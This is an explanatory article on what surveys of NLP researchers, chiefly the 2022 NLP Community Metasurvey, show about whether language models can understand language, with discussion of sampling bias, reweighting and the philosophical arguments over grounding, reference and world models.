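# What surveys of NLP researchers say about whether language models understand meaning and could lead to superintelligence

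## Who has polled researchers about language models, and what do the questions mean?

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey, an online poll of researchers who build and study language software. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports that 51% of those who took a side thought that some computer program that learns from text alone could understand language. This number is easy to misread because the form did not define "understand" and the respondents were a small, self-selected part of their field.

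### Who NLP researchers are

Natural language processing (NLP) is the research field that builds and studies computer systems that handle human language, such as translation software or programs that answer questions about a document. Its main scholarly society is the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Michael and colleagues wanted a membership test that anyone could check, so they defined their target group as people who had co-authored at least two papers in three years at the ACL's core venues, meaning its conferences and two journals. They counted 6,323 such people in the society's online archive.

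Machine-learning researchers are a broader group that only partly overlaps with NLP researchers. Machine learning covers any program that learns from examples, including programs that recognise images or steer robots, and its best-known conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) are separate from the ACL's. Many NLP researchers submit papers to both, but a career computer-vision researcher would not normally meet the two-paper test and has less reason to hold a view about syntax.

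The NLP field and the staff of AI companies only partly overlap. Of the respondents Michael and colleagues counted, 73% worked in academia and 22% in industry, and most of the industry group described their jobs as oriented towards publishing. The target group excluded engineers who train a company's largest models but never publish at an ACL venue. So the poll mostly records the views of university researchers, who probably do not have the earliest access to the newest systems.

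### The words in the questions

A language model is a program that learns to predict text. In training, the program is given a stretch of writing and predicts the next word or piece of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the right continuation a little more likely next time. After enough repetitions, the model can also write by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text and predicting again. A text-only model learns only from writing, while a multimodal model also learns from images, sound or sensor data. Michael and colleagues wrote a separate item (a survey question or statement) for each kind. Their multimodal examples included "actuator data", the signals that drive a device such as a robot's arm.

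**Understanding** means grasping what language means, but people disagree about what that requires. Suppose a guest says "it's cold in here" and the host shuts the window. On one reading, the host has shown understanding by responding appropriately. On a more demanding reading, he understands because he knows what cold feels like and can tell what the guest wants, and a gadget that shut the window whenever it heard the word "cold" would understand nothing. The 2022 item was about understanding "in some non-trivial sense", but it didn't define "non-trivial". Michael and colleagues told respondents to answer according to how they thought the community *should* use the word "understanding". They deliberately gave no definition because any definition would have settled part of the dispute in advance.

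**Grounding** is the connection between words and the things, perceptions or actions they refer to. Someone who has bitten into a lemon has grounding for the word "sour" that a person who has only read about lemons lacks. Much of the disagreement about text-only models is over how far reading can make up for the lack of such experience.

A **world model** is a system's internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and changes, which the system uses to produce its outputs. People use one to cross their living room in the dark, and it can be wrong if somebody has moved a chair. For a language model given a list of chess moves, the question is whether it represents something like a board, or only which moves tend to follow which.

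**Intelligence** is even harder to define. A navigation device finds the shortest route faster than any driver, but the driver is the one who copes when the road has flooded, and people disagree about which of these counts as intelligence. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) handled the problem differently from the 2022 poll. They drew on an existing collection of 72 definitions to produce ten criteria, such as reasoning, planning and adaptability, gave each a short working definition, and asked researchers which ones were part of their own use of the term. They left three more criteria, including language understanding, for respondents to interpret as they liked.

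**Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. It would be like a colleague who could move from accounting to legal work and then plan the office trip, learning each job as it came. Definitions vary a lot, and Michael and colleagues again did not give one.

**Superintelligence** is AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Chess programs are already far better than the best human players, but only at chess. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has petitioned to halt the development of superintelligence, defines it as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, from September 2026. In the same article, Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, gave a more extreme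 example that would "certainly count": a system smarter than all eight billion people together. A survey respondent thinking of AI that outperforms each individual human could answer a question about likelihood or timing very differently from one thinking of AI that outperforms humanity combined.

Another common term is **scaling**, which means improving models by using more computation and data with largely the same methods.

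### A design borrowed from philosophers

Michael and colleagues took their design from the PhilPapers Survey, which Bourget and Chalmers describe in *What do philosophers believe?* (2014). In November 2009 the two philosophers emailed all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading philosophy departments, most of them in English-speaking countries, and asked them 30 questions. The questions were very short ("God: theism or atheism?"). Respondents could accept an answer, lean toward it, or choose from a long list of other replies, including "the question is too unclear to answer". Anyone else could also take the survey, and PhilPapers gives a total of 3,226 respondents, but Bourget and Chalmers mainly analyzed the invited faculty's answers.

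Bourget and Chalmers ran the PhilPapers Survey partly out of curiosity and partly because they suspected that philosophers misjudge what their colleagues think. In *On the Conception and Design of the PhilPapers Survey*, they argue that a field's "received wisdom" may depend less on what most members think than on what they believe their colleagues think. A philosopher who wrongly believes that her colleagues reject some distinction may leave it out of a paper that needed it. To catch such mistakes, Bourget and Chalmers also ran the Metasurvey, in which philosophers predicted the results of the main survey.

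PhilPapers reports that on many questions the faculty's average estimate of its own views was off by 20 percentage points or more. For example, faculty members expected that, among colleagues who took a side, 68% would say aesthetic value is subjective and 32% would say it is objective. The actual figures were 45% and 54%, so they had the majority view wrong.

Bourget and Chalmers left their terms unexplained because they found longer questions hard to write without bias, each clarification called for another, and people would report the results under short labels anyway. They accept that, as a result, nobody can assume that all respondents read "naturalism" in the same way. The 2022 poll of NLP researchers has the same weakness with "understand" and "AGI".

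Michael and colleagues departed from the model in other respects. They asked people to agree or disagree with full statements, and used this form for predictions as well as opinions. Their paper also gives each statement a short title, but respondents saw only the statements. The one titled "LMs understand language" was a longer and more cautious sentence about what *some* model *could* do *given enough data and computational resources*. A reader who sees only the title will wrongly take the result as a judgment of the chatbots of 2022.

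### How to read a poll of a research field

A poll's **target population** is the people whose views it is supposed to represent, and its **response rate** is the share of them who answer. Bourget and Chalmers got answers from 931 of the 1,972 philosophers in their target population, or 47.2%. Michael and colleagues received 480 completed forms but published results only for the 327 people who met the two-paper test, about 5% of their target population of 6,323.

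A sample of 327 isn't small in itself. If the respondents had been chosen at random, the usual 95% margin of error for a result near one half would be 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 327), or about 5.4 percentage points, so a result of 51% could reflect either a narrow majority or a narrow minority. But the respondents chose to take part, and the formula doesn't account for the bias that self-selection can introduce.

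The response rate affects how far a poll's result can be from the true figure. Suppose that half of the people who answer agree with a statement, but only 40% of those who don't answer would have agreed. With a response rate of 47%, the true figure for the whole population is about 45%, which is a tolerable error. With a response rate of 5%, it is just over 40%, and the poll provides almost no information about the people who didn't answer. We can't tell from the poll whether the NLP researchers who didn't respond think differently from those who did.

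The sample shows signs of skew, though. Michael and colleagues advertised through the ACL's mailing list, at its 2022 conference in Dublin, on Slack and on Twitter, and promised a $10 charity donation for each respondent. Twitter brought in 37% of respondents. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of ACL members, and people in Asia and the Pacific made up 8%, compared with 26% of members. Students were also a smaller share of respondents than of ACL members, but it is unclear whether they were a smaller share than among recently published authors, which is the more relevant comparison. The share of men, 67%, looked about right for the field.

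Højer and colleagues recruited respondents through seven mailing lists, two social networks and research groups in their own circles. They can't know how many people saw the invitation, so their poll has no response rate. They acknowledge that a survey on "intelligence" may attract people with an unusual interest in the subject. Another 86 people started the form but didn't finish it, and many of them stopped just after the background questions. Højer and colleagues take this as a hint that researchers struggle to say what they mean by "intelligence". That may be right, but people also abandon online forms for unrelated reasons.

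Michael and colleagues used a forced choice between agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree and disagree, with no neutral midpoint. They asked people with even a slight preference to pick a side, with "depends, leaning negative" counting as weak disagreement. Anyone who couldn't choose could call the question ill-posed, say they had too little information or decline to answer. The published percentages leave out these responses and combine the weak answers with the strong ones. If two of ten researchers agreed, three weakly agreed, four disagreed to some degree and one called the question ill-posed, the published figure would be 56% agreement (five out of nine), although only two agreed without reservation.

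A **meta-question** asks respondents to predict their colleagues' answers. After each block of statements, Michael and colleagues asked what share of the target population would agree or weakly agree, in steps of 20 percentage points. Comparing the average guess with the actual figure shows where researchers misjudge their field's views. Michael and colleagues argue that this comparison is somewhat more robust than the raw percentages, because vague wording affects the opinion and the prediction alike. It doesn't correct for self-selection, however, because respondents were predicting the views of the whole target population, and their guesses can be checked only against the 5% who replied.

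Michael and colleagues looked for issues on which researchers disagreed in public, brainstormed a long list, cut it by vote to roughly 30 and tried out drafts on about 26 people. A poll built this way will contain many close splits because it measures how the field divides on its known controversies. Those splits don't show that NLP researchers disagree about most things.

### The polls side by side

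| Poll | Date | Population | Respondents | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2022 metasurvey, by Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | NLP researchers with at least two recent papers at ACL venues | 327 | Controversies in NLP, including language understanding, scaling, AGI and ethics |
| The Copenhagen survey, by Højer and colleagues | November 2024–January 2025 | Researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and other fields | 303 | What "intelligence" means, and whether systems based on language models have it |
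| The PhilPapers Survey, by Bourget and Chalmers | November–December 2009 | Faculty of 99 philosophy departments | 931 | 30 questions in philosophy (a model for the 2022 design) |

Only the 2022 metasurvey reports on NLP researchers alone. The Copenhagen survey, run by researchers at two universities in that city, sampled a wider field in which NLP researchers were one of the larger groups. It also leans academic, with 240 of its 303 respondents working or studying at a university. It didn't repeat the 2022 questions, so differences between the two polls may come from the people, the wording or the two and a half years in between.

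Other polls include AI researchers outside NLP. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society for AI, included a survey in its 2025 report on the future of AI research. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked authors at machine-learning conferences when AI will reach stated levels of capability and what it will do. These polls bear on AGI and on timing, but as Højer and colleagues point out, surveys about when AGI will arrive don't focus on how respondents define their terms.

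Neither the 2022 metasurvey nor the Copenhagen survey has a question that mentions "superintelligence" or "world models", so readers can only infer NLP researchers' views on those subjects from their answers about understanding, intelligence and AGI. The inference is loose, because a person can think that today's methods lead towards AGI and still doubt that anything far beyond human ability will follow.

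## What did NLP researchers say in 2022 about language models and understanding?

Three statements in the 2022 metasurvey were about understanding. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language. This is the best-known of the three results and the one that depends most on who answered the survey. A larger share, 67%, agreed that a model could understand language if it also learned from images and other data, but only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding.

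### Writing the statements and finding respondents

Michael and colleagues tested a draft of their survey in six pilot sessions in February and March 2022 with people from computer science and linguistics departments, mostly in the United States. Participants took the draft, then joined a group video call to discuss which questions seemed leading, which they might refuse to answer and what might make them quit partway. Some groups worked more on AI ethics and others more on machine learning, so the team could catch wording that only one side would find neutral.

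Pilot participants often nudged the survey team towards framings that people saw as up for debate, according to the team's comment on *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post in which one of the organisers summarised the results. A near-even split may therefore partly reflect the editing, and the team could probably have written a statement about understanding that most researchers would accept, or one that most would reject.

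The final survey took about 20 minutes to complete. Instead of using the four-point scale, respondents could call a statement ill-posed, say they knew too little or decline to answer. Fewer than 20% chose one of these three options on any statement, and fewer than 10% did so on three-quarters of the statements.

Besides advertising the survey generally, Michael and colleagues posted it on WeChat to reach researchers in China and sent personal invitations to 568 authors with at least eight qualifying papers. *Call for Participation in the NLP Community Metasurvey* (Michael, 2022), an invitation sent to a mailing list for linguists, gave five examples of open questions in the field, including whether language models understand language or ever will. This advertising may have influenced who took part, since researchers with strong feelings about that question had more reason to respond than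 those tired of the debate.

The published results come from 327 people who qualified by reporting at least two recent ACL papers. The survey was anonymous by default, so the team mostly could not verify those reports.

### The three statements

All three statements were about what is possible, and none named an existing model. The table paraphrases them. A generative model produces text or other output, and a benchmark is a standard set of test questions that researchers use to compare models.

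| Statement (paraphrased) | Agreed | Range from sampling error alone |
|---|---|---|
| With enough data and computing power, some generative model that learns only from text could understand language in a non-trivial sense | 51% | 46–56% |
| With enough data and computing power, some generative model that also learns from other data, such as images or sensor readings, could understand language in a non-trivial sense | 67% | 62–72% |
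| In principle, a model's results on text-only benchmarks can show how far it understands language | 36% | 31–41% |

The ranges come from the standard margin-of-error formula, which treats the 327 respondents as a random sample. Each percentage is based on slightly fewer answers, because it excludes people who didn't agree or disagree. If 20% of respondents had been excluded, the margin would grow from about 5 points to about 6. Assuming, generously, that the sample is random, the second statement has majority support and the third doesn't, while support for the first could be above or below half.

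Comparing the first two results gives a rough picture of where people stood. It would be odd to think that a text-only model could understand language but that no model with access to pictures could. If nearly everyone who accepted the first statement also accepted the second, then respondents fell into three groups:

- about 51% thought text could be enough
- about 16% thought text wasn't enough but richer data could be
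- about 33% rejected both statements

The 16% presumably think a model needs grounding to understand language. The 33% are harder to explain. The second statement allowed the model images, sensor readings, signals from a robot's motors and as much computing power as it needed, so lack of contact with the world is probably not their only objection. Some may think a system that works by generating likely outputs should never be said to "understand", however good the outputs are. Others may have doubted that any amount of recorded data can replace living among other people. The survey didn't ask for reasons, so these explanations are guesses.

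Many respondents complained in the comment boxes that the lack of a fixed definition made these statements harder to answer, but only 3–5% called any of the three ill-posed. Most of those who complained apparently answered using their own definitions.

### How someone can accept the first statement and reject the third

The first and third results seem inconsistent at first. Since 51% of respondents accepted the first statement and only 36% accepted the third, at least about 15% must have accepted the first and rejected the third. (The figure is approximate because slightly different people didn't take a position on each statement.) The actual share is probably higher, since some people who rejected the first statement will have accepted the third.

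These answers are consistent. Suppose two students get the same mark in a written history exam. One worked out from her textbook why the war started, and the other memorised last year's model answers. The first student gained her understanding from text, but their marks don't show which of them understands. Similarly, the first survey statement is about whether a model could gain understanding, and the third is about whether a tester could detect it. Michael and colleagues also suggest that some respondents may believe a model can learn certain things from text alone, but that nobody can measure those things using text alone.

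Respondents could reach this position for different reasons. Someone who thinks understanding depends on how a model arrives at its answers would want to examine its internal workings, because a model that has memorised a shortcut can get the same score as one that hasn't. Someone who cares more about grounding might want to connect the model to a camera and test whether it can point out a chipped cup. Both could still believe that the model learned what it needed from text.

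The word "degree" may also have made people less likely to agree with the third statement, which was about evaluating the degree to which a model understands. A person might trust a test to detect that a model understands nothing, but not to measure how much other models understand. Although the statement included the words "in principle", some respondents may have been judging the benchmarks they knew. Benchmarks weren't popular, since 88% agreed elsewhere in the survey that the field focuses too much on optimising performance on them.

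A researcher can also reject the first statement and trust well-designed reading tests without contradiction, if they expect text-only models to keep failing those tests.

A researcher who accepts both statements should take rising benchmark scores as evidence that models are getting closer to understanding. One who accepts the first but rejects the third would need some other kind of evidence before saying that a particular model understands.

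### Men and women, Americans and Europeans

Overall, 51% agreed with the first statement, that a text-only model could understand language, but agreement varied widely between groups. Men agreed more often than women (58% to 37%), and people in the United States more often than people in Europe (61% to 31%). The gap between men and women was about as large on the third statement, that text-only tests can measure understanding, with 43% of men and 21% of women agreeing.

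These groups are small, with 218 men, 81 women, 189 people in the United States and about 75 in Europe. On the first statement, the gap between men and women is 21 points, and the gap between the United States and Europe is 30 points. Applying the same formula to the difference between two groups gives margins of about 12 and 13 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either gap. Michael and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a bootstrap test, which draws many new samples from the actual answers to see how much a result varies by chance.

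It is much less clear why the groups differ. Women in the survey were also more likely than men to say that explicit representations of linguistic structure will be necessary for some important problems (65% against 42%). This could be because more of the women came from linguistics and more of the men from machine learning, in which case the gap would have more to do with training than with gender. Something similar could be true of the two continents, if European departments kept closer ties to linguistics. Testing these ideas would require breaking the answers down by gender, region and specialism at once, and with 81 women in the sample, the groups would soon become too small to use.

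Opinions also varied within each group. More than a third of the women and almost a third of the Europeans agreed with the first statement, while about four in ten of the Americans disagreed. Across the whole survey, Michael and colleagues found more variation within demographic groups than between them.

Still, the roughly even split among NLP researchers depends on the mix of Americans and Europeans in the sample. Most American respondents thought text-only models could understand language, while a larger majority of European respondents disagreed.

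### Reweighting the answers by region

The survey's respondents did not match the ACL's membership by region, which matters because answers differed between regions. The table gives the shares that Michael and colleagues report for both groups, with membership as of summer 2021. The ACL's *Members by Country* (2021) lists 1,289 members in the United States, a little over a third of the total.

| Region | Share of respondents | Share of ACL members |
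|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 35% |
| Europe | 23% | 29% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 8% | 26% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5% | 4% |
| Canada | 2% | 4% |
| South America and the Caribbean | 1% | 2% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Preferred not to say | 2% | – |

Reweighting means estimating what the result would have been if each region had counted in proportion to its share of members. The following is an illustration, not a corrected result.

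The paper gives agreement rates for the United States (61%) and Europe (31%), but not for everyone else, so the first step is to work out what the others must have said for the total to come to 51%. The others made up about 19% of the sample:

(51 − 0.58 × 61 − 0.23 × 31) / 0.19 ≈ 45%

The second step is to combine the three rates using the membership shares, with 36% for everyone outside the United States and Europe:

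0.35 × 61 + 0.29 × 31 + 0.36 × 45 ≈ 47%

Correcting for one known bias turns a narrow majority in favour into a narrow majority against. But the shift of about 4 points is smaller than the sampling error, so it doesn't establish that the true figure is 47%.

The 45% is the weak point in this calculation because it comes from about 60 people, only about 26 of whom were in Asia and the Pacific, a region with more than a quarter of ACL members. If the region's researchers agreed at the American rate of 61%, the reweighted total would be about 51%, the same as the published figure. At the European rate of 31%, it would be about 43%. The survey provides very little evidence about which is closer to the truth. China had 9% of members but 3% of respondents, and India and Japan each had about 5% of members but only around 1% of respondents.

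Michael and colleagues noticed the lack of answers from China while the survey was still open, but their WeChat posts and personal emails brought in few more. They also mention evidence that American and Chinese machine-learning researchers have largely separate citation networks. If the two communities don't read each other's work much, we have little reason to assume they share opinions about whether language models understand meaning.

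The team considered statistical corrections of this kind but decided against them, partly because they had no demographic data on their target population, recently published authors. Using ACL members as a stand-in could add a new bias. The team also had too few respondents from the underrepresented regions, so giving those answers more weight would mostly amplify noise. And if the few researchers in Asia who responded were not typical of researchers there, counting each of them three times would make the results worse.

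These are good reasons to publish the raw percentages, but not to trust them as an estimate for the field, and the team doesn't claim otherwise.

### What the sample can bear

Gender is the least worrying of the known biases. The comparison available to Michael and colleagues was the ACL's 2017 conference in Vancouver, where men made up 70% of attendees. That is close to men's share of respondents, so reweighting by gender would hardly change the result.

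The possible over-representation of Twitter users is a bigger worry. About three-quarters of respondents used Twitter to follow or discuss NLP research, and only 21% rarely or never did. Nobody knows what share of the whole field uses it this way, so the results can't be reweighted to match, and it isn't obvious which way the bias would push the answers on understanding. The team says it partly wanted to study the field's public debate, much of which took place on Twitter. That is a reasonable defence if the question is what people in the debate think, but it doesn't account for the thousands of eligible researchers who may never have seen the survey.

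Academics and senior researchers were probably overrepresented too, since 41% of respondents were faculty or senior managers and the personal invitations went only to people who had published a lot. The academic tilt affects some results. For example, 82% of academics said that private companies have too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of people in industry. It may matter less for the results on understanding, where Michael and colleagues single out differences by gender and location.

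Even if one in five respondents had declined to agree or disagree with the first statement, well over a hundred published NLP researchers would have been on each side of it. So even if recruitment was biased, NLP researchers were not unanimous about it in 2022.

The ranking of the three statements by agreement is also more reliable than the individual figures. The same people responded to all three, so a bias that raised agreement with one may well have raised agreement with another. For instance, Americans were more likely than other respondents to agree with both the text-only and the multimodal statements. A sample with fewer Americans would probably have had lower figures for both, with the multimodal figure still higher.

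About half of the 327 researchers in the sample believed that text-only models could understand language. For the whole field, "about half" is a guess with a wide margin of error, so it isn't clear from this sample whether most NLP researchers held this view.

Michael and colleagues describe their results as a record of opinion and say that a majority vote can't resolve the issues. Michael told potential respondents in the invitation that the survey was "not the final word in any debate". They advise people who write for other NLP researchers to argue for their view on whether language models understand language instead of assuming it. Some NLP researchers think it obvious that the models do, and some think it obviously impossible, so a paper that takes either view for granted starts from a premise that a large share of its readers reject.

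## Why do researchers disagree about whether text alone can teach meaning?

Researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by "meaning". Some think meaning is a link between words and something outside language, and that text contains only the words. Others think it lies mostly in the relations between concepts, which people's writing records in great detail. Researchers also have a factual disagreement about what a language model builds inside itself when it learns to predict text.

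By 2022, researchers were already debating whether a text-only model could understand language, and survey respondents that year split 51% to 49%. Michael and colleagues cite three publications as background to the survey question, two of which argue that such a model could not. In the third, a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Christopher Potts and colleagues say it is far from obvious that future models could ever understand language. But they know of no definitive reason why not, and conclude that scepticism may be premature.

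### An octopus on a telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system that learns only from form cannot learn meaning, however much form it gets. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers can use them to convey. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. If a guest says "it's cold in here" because they want the window closed, a transcript contains the sentence but not the wish. A text-only model is trained on many expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller think it cannot learn how the two are paired.

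They illustrate this with a story:

1. A and B, two English speakers alone on separate islands, send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable.
2. O, a very intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies.
3. O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation.
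4. A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's thoughts. O has no idea what coconuts or ropes are, but B used to praise similar messages, so O replies "Cool idea, great job!" and A is satisfied.
5. A bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O can't help.

According to Bender and Koller, A herself supplied the meaning she found in the reply about the catapult. People who write English sentences usually want to communicate something, so she assumed that her correspondent did too. If that is right, a fluent conversation is poor evidence of understanding, because the human reader may be supplying the meaning. Bender and Koller also tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

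The bear is the least convincing part of the story. O has read only two islanders' messages, while a large language model learns from a vast amount of writing, including writing about bears. Many people who have never met a bear could pass on decent advice from a book. Bender and Koller reply that the quantity of text is irrelevant, because people keep thinking of new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But they assume that a system without meaning can only memorise. A system that has picked up general patterns can respond to messages it has never encountered.

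Two of their other thought experiments are harder to answer. In one, a model learns from all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing what a program outputs, and is then asked to run a program. In the other, a model learns from English text and, separately, from photos without captions, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that these tests are unfair, and their point is that the training data don't connect code to its outputs or words to pictures, as the model would need.

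They also answer the common claim that children learn language just by listening. Dutch-speaking children who watch German television don't learn German from it. Babies learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person who interacted with them, but not from television or radio. This is good evidence about children but weaker evidence about machines, which may not have to learn the way children do.

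The conclusion also applies only to systems that learn solely by predicting text. Bender and Koller accept that photos, or records of which conversations succeeded, could supply some of the missing link between text and meaning, so a researcher could agree with them and still have been among the 67% who thought a multimodal model could understand language. The argument doesn't cover most of the chatbots people use in 2026 either, because companies also train them on human feedback and often on images.

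### What the mathematics proves

The Java example has a gap because programmers often write unit tests, which are short checks that a piece of code gives the right result. If `x = 3` comes before `assert x == 3`, a learner could start to work out what the equals sign does. Bender and Koller reply that a learner could only use these checks if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked whether such checks would be enough even for an ideal learner with unlimited data.

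They gave this learner a very generous helper, an "assertion oracle". The learner can name any two expressions, e and e′, and any surrounding context, κ, and the oracle reports whether the two have the same value there:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in context κ, and 0 otherwise

After a finite number of questions, the learner has to turn each expression into a representation. A separate procedure, which can't consult the oracle, then compares two representations and decides whether the expressions have the same value in a given context. If the procedure is right every time, the learner has "emulated" the language. The learner only has to capture which expressions have the same value, without connecting any of them to an object in the world.

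This is possible in some languages. "2+2" has the same value wherever it appears in a sum, and Merrill and colleagues call a language *strongly transparent* if all its expressions behave this way. The learner goes through every possible string in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each one has the same value as the target expression, and records the position of the first match. The search always ends, because in the worst case it reaches the target itself. Since "2+2" and "3+1" have the same value, they lead to the same position, and the final procedure only has to compare two numbers.

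Emulation can become impossible when an expression's value depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small programming languages, each with its own secret number M, which may be infinite. Every program contains a number n and a function that checks whether n is less than M. The learner needs to know when this function has the same value as "True". Suppose it asks about n = 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and the oracle answers "yes" each time. The answer could be "yes" for every n, because M is infinite, or it could change to "no" at n = 1,000,001, because that is M. The learner has to stop asking at some point, and M could still be either infinite or just above the largest n it tried. Its representation will be wrong for one of those two languages.

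The proof is sound, but its standard is very strict. The learner must be right in every context for every language in the family. Merrill and colleagues note that if n had an upper limit, the learner could find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range. For a limit of one million, that takes about 20 questions. They also say people arguably understand a language even if they sometimes make mistakes, and they leave a more tolerant version of the theorem to future work.

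The proof applies equally to a person who could ask only the oracle, and a camera would help only if M appeared in the picture. The learner fails because finitely many examples can't rule out every exception. Merrill and colleagues' proof doesn't cover natural languages such as English, but they expect a similar result to hold because natural languages also have expressions, such as pronouns, whose reference changes with context. Their theorem is a good argument against the claim that text guarantees perfect understanding, but the 2022 survey statement was only about understanding "in some non-trivial sense".

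### Meaning as a web of concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the premise that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. "Justice" means something although there is no object to point at, and people can think about an "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists. Piantadosi and Hill argue that objects can't determine the concept even for an everyday word like "stamp", because nobody has considered all the possible stamps in advance. A typical postage stamp is a small piece of paper, but people would accept one made of glass, or an electronic tag inside the envelope. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to get it delivered. That description connects "stamp" to "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and on this view such connections make up most of the word's meaning.

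Philosophers call this conceptual role theory. It supports the case for text-only models because people's concepts shape what they write, so a learner may be able to work backwards from the writing to the concepts. Piantadosi and Hill compare this inference to building a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which is possible because gravity causes the movement.

They also point to experiments in which Abdou and colleagues found that a model trained on text recovers important parts of the geometry of colour, meaning which colours are close to which. Patel and Pavlick found that large language models could match their concepts to the real ones after a few examples linking words to the world. If that holds widely, Bender and Koller underestimate the octopus. After seeing a few objects from the island, O might work out which of the others is the coconut.

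Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that models have the full human meaning of words. They say that models still reason less consistently than people and lack knowledge of the goals and desires behind what people say. But they see reference as an optional part of a concept, important for some words and irrelevant for others. They argue that "coconut" can mean something to the octopus even if it doesn't know what a coconut looks like, just as "water" meant something to people before they knew that water was H₂O.

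Bender and Koller raise an old objection to this view, which they take from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Someone who doesn't speak Chinese can't learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese, because every definition leads only to more unknown words. Piantadosi and Hill partly answer this by citing work by Lample and colleagues, whose software matched the words of two languages without being given any translations. It lined up the patterns of relations that models had learned from text in each language. So relations between words carry more information than the dictionary example suggests.

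But the software still only relates words to other words. To connect words to actual coconuts, a system needs at least a few links between words and things outside the text. The two sides could agree on that and still disagree about what to call a system that has the whole web of relations between words but no such links. Piantadosi and Hill would say it already has part of the meaning, while Bender and Koller would say it has only a reflection of the meaning.

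### Words that already refer

Another reply accepts that words must connect to the world but denies that each speaker has to make the connection personally. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start with an example in which ants at a picnic happen to form the pattern "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, while a logic student called Luke texts the same sentence. The ants haven't made a claim about anyone, but Luke has made one about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, even though it is false because Kurt Gödel proved this.

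Luke's knowledge can't explain the difference, because he has read only one sentence about Peano and it was false. Mandelkern and Linzen draw on externalism, a view developed by the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. According to externalists, Luke's word refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back, speaker by speaker, to Peano. What a word refers to can also depend on experts. Many people who can't tell an elm from a beech still mean beeches when they say "beech", because they rely on people who can.

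On this account, a language model's training text contains more than bare form, because its words have histories that may be enough to connect the model's output to the world. The main question is then whether the model belongs to the community of speakers, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. A sceptic could object that a speaker must at least intend to use a word as others do, and that a model has no intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen reject stricter versions of this requirement, such as requiring a speaker to think consciously about what a word refers to. They leave open whether a model could have a simpler, implicit intention, but they warn against holding models to a higher standard than small children, who use names successfully without a clear idea of how names work.

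They end with Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. He gradually learns to send sensible messages, including "Get me out of here!", and most people would accept that his words refer to things outside. The example makes a strong case that isolation doesn't prevent reference. It is less helpful on intentions, because Izzy is human and we readily assume he has them.

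Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) that a model's words can refer derivatively. If a program copies the word "Shakespeare" from its source text, the copy refers to Shakespeare because the original did.

Copying also shows that reference has little to do with understanding, since a photocopy of a biography is about its subject even though the photocopier understands nothing. Luke, too, can refer to Peano while understanding next to nothing about him. Mandelkern and Linzen address only whether a model's words refer, not whether the model itself refers to anything by using them. A survey respondent could therefore accept their whole argument and still deny that text-only models understand language, but would need a better reason than the models' lack of contact with the world.

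### Looking inside a model that learned Othello

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested what a particular model had learned, which thought experiments can't reveal. In *Emergent World Representations*, they trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. The model's "text" was 20 million random but legal games, written as lists of squares. The researchers didn't give it the rules or tell it there was a board. Its only task was to predict a legal next move.

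The researchers then used a **probe** to look for a representation of the board inside the model. Each layer of the model turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small, separate program trained to predict some fact from these numbers, in this case whether a given square is empty, black or white. If the probe predicts well on positions it hasn't seen before, the activations must contain information about the board. Li and colleagues also applied probes to an untrained network for comparison, since even random processing preserves some information about the moves.

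A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues also carried out an **intervention**. They paused the model partway through its calculation, altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and then let the calculation continue. If the model relies on its internal board, its predictions should now be legal on the altered board. They tried this on 1,000 positions that can occur in a real game and 1,000 that can't. They counted an error for each legal move missing from the model's top predictions and each illegal move among them.

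| Test | Othello model | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Top predictions that were illegal moves | 0.01% | 93.29% (untrained network) |
| Squares that the best probe got wrong | 1.7% | 26.2% (untrained network) |
| Errors per altered board, possible positions | 0.12 | 2.68 (predictions left unchanged) |
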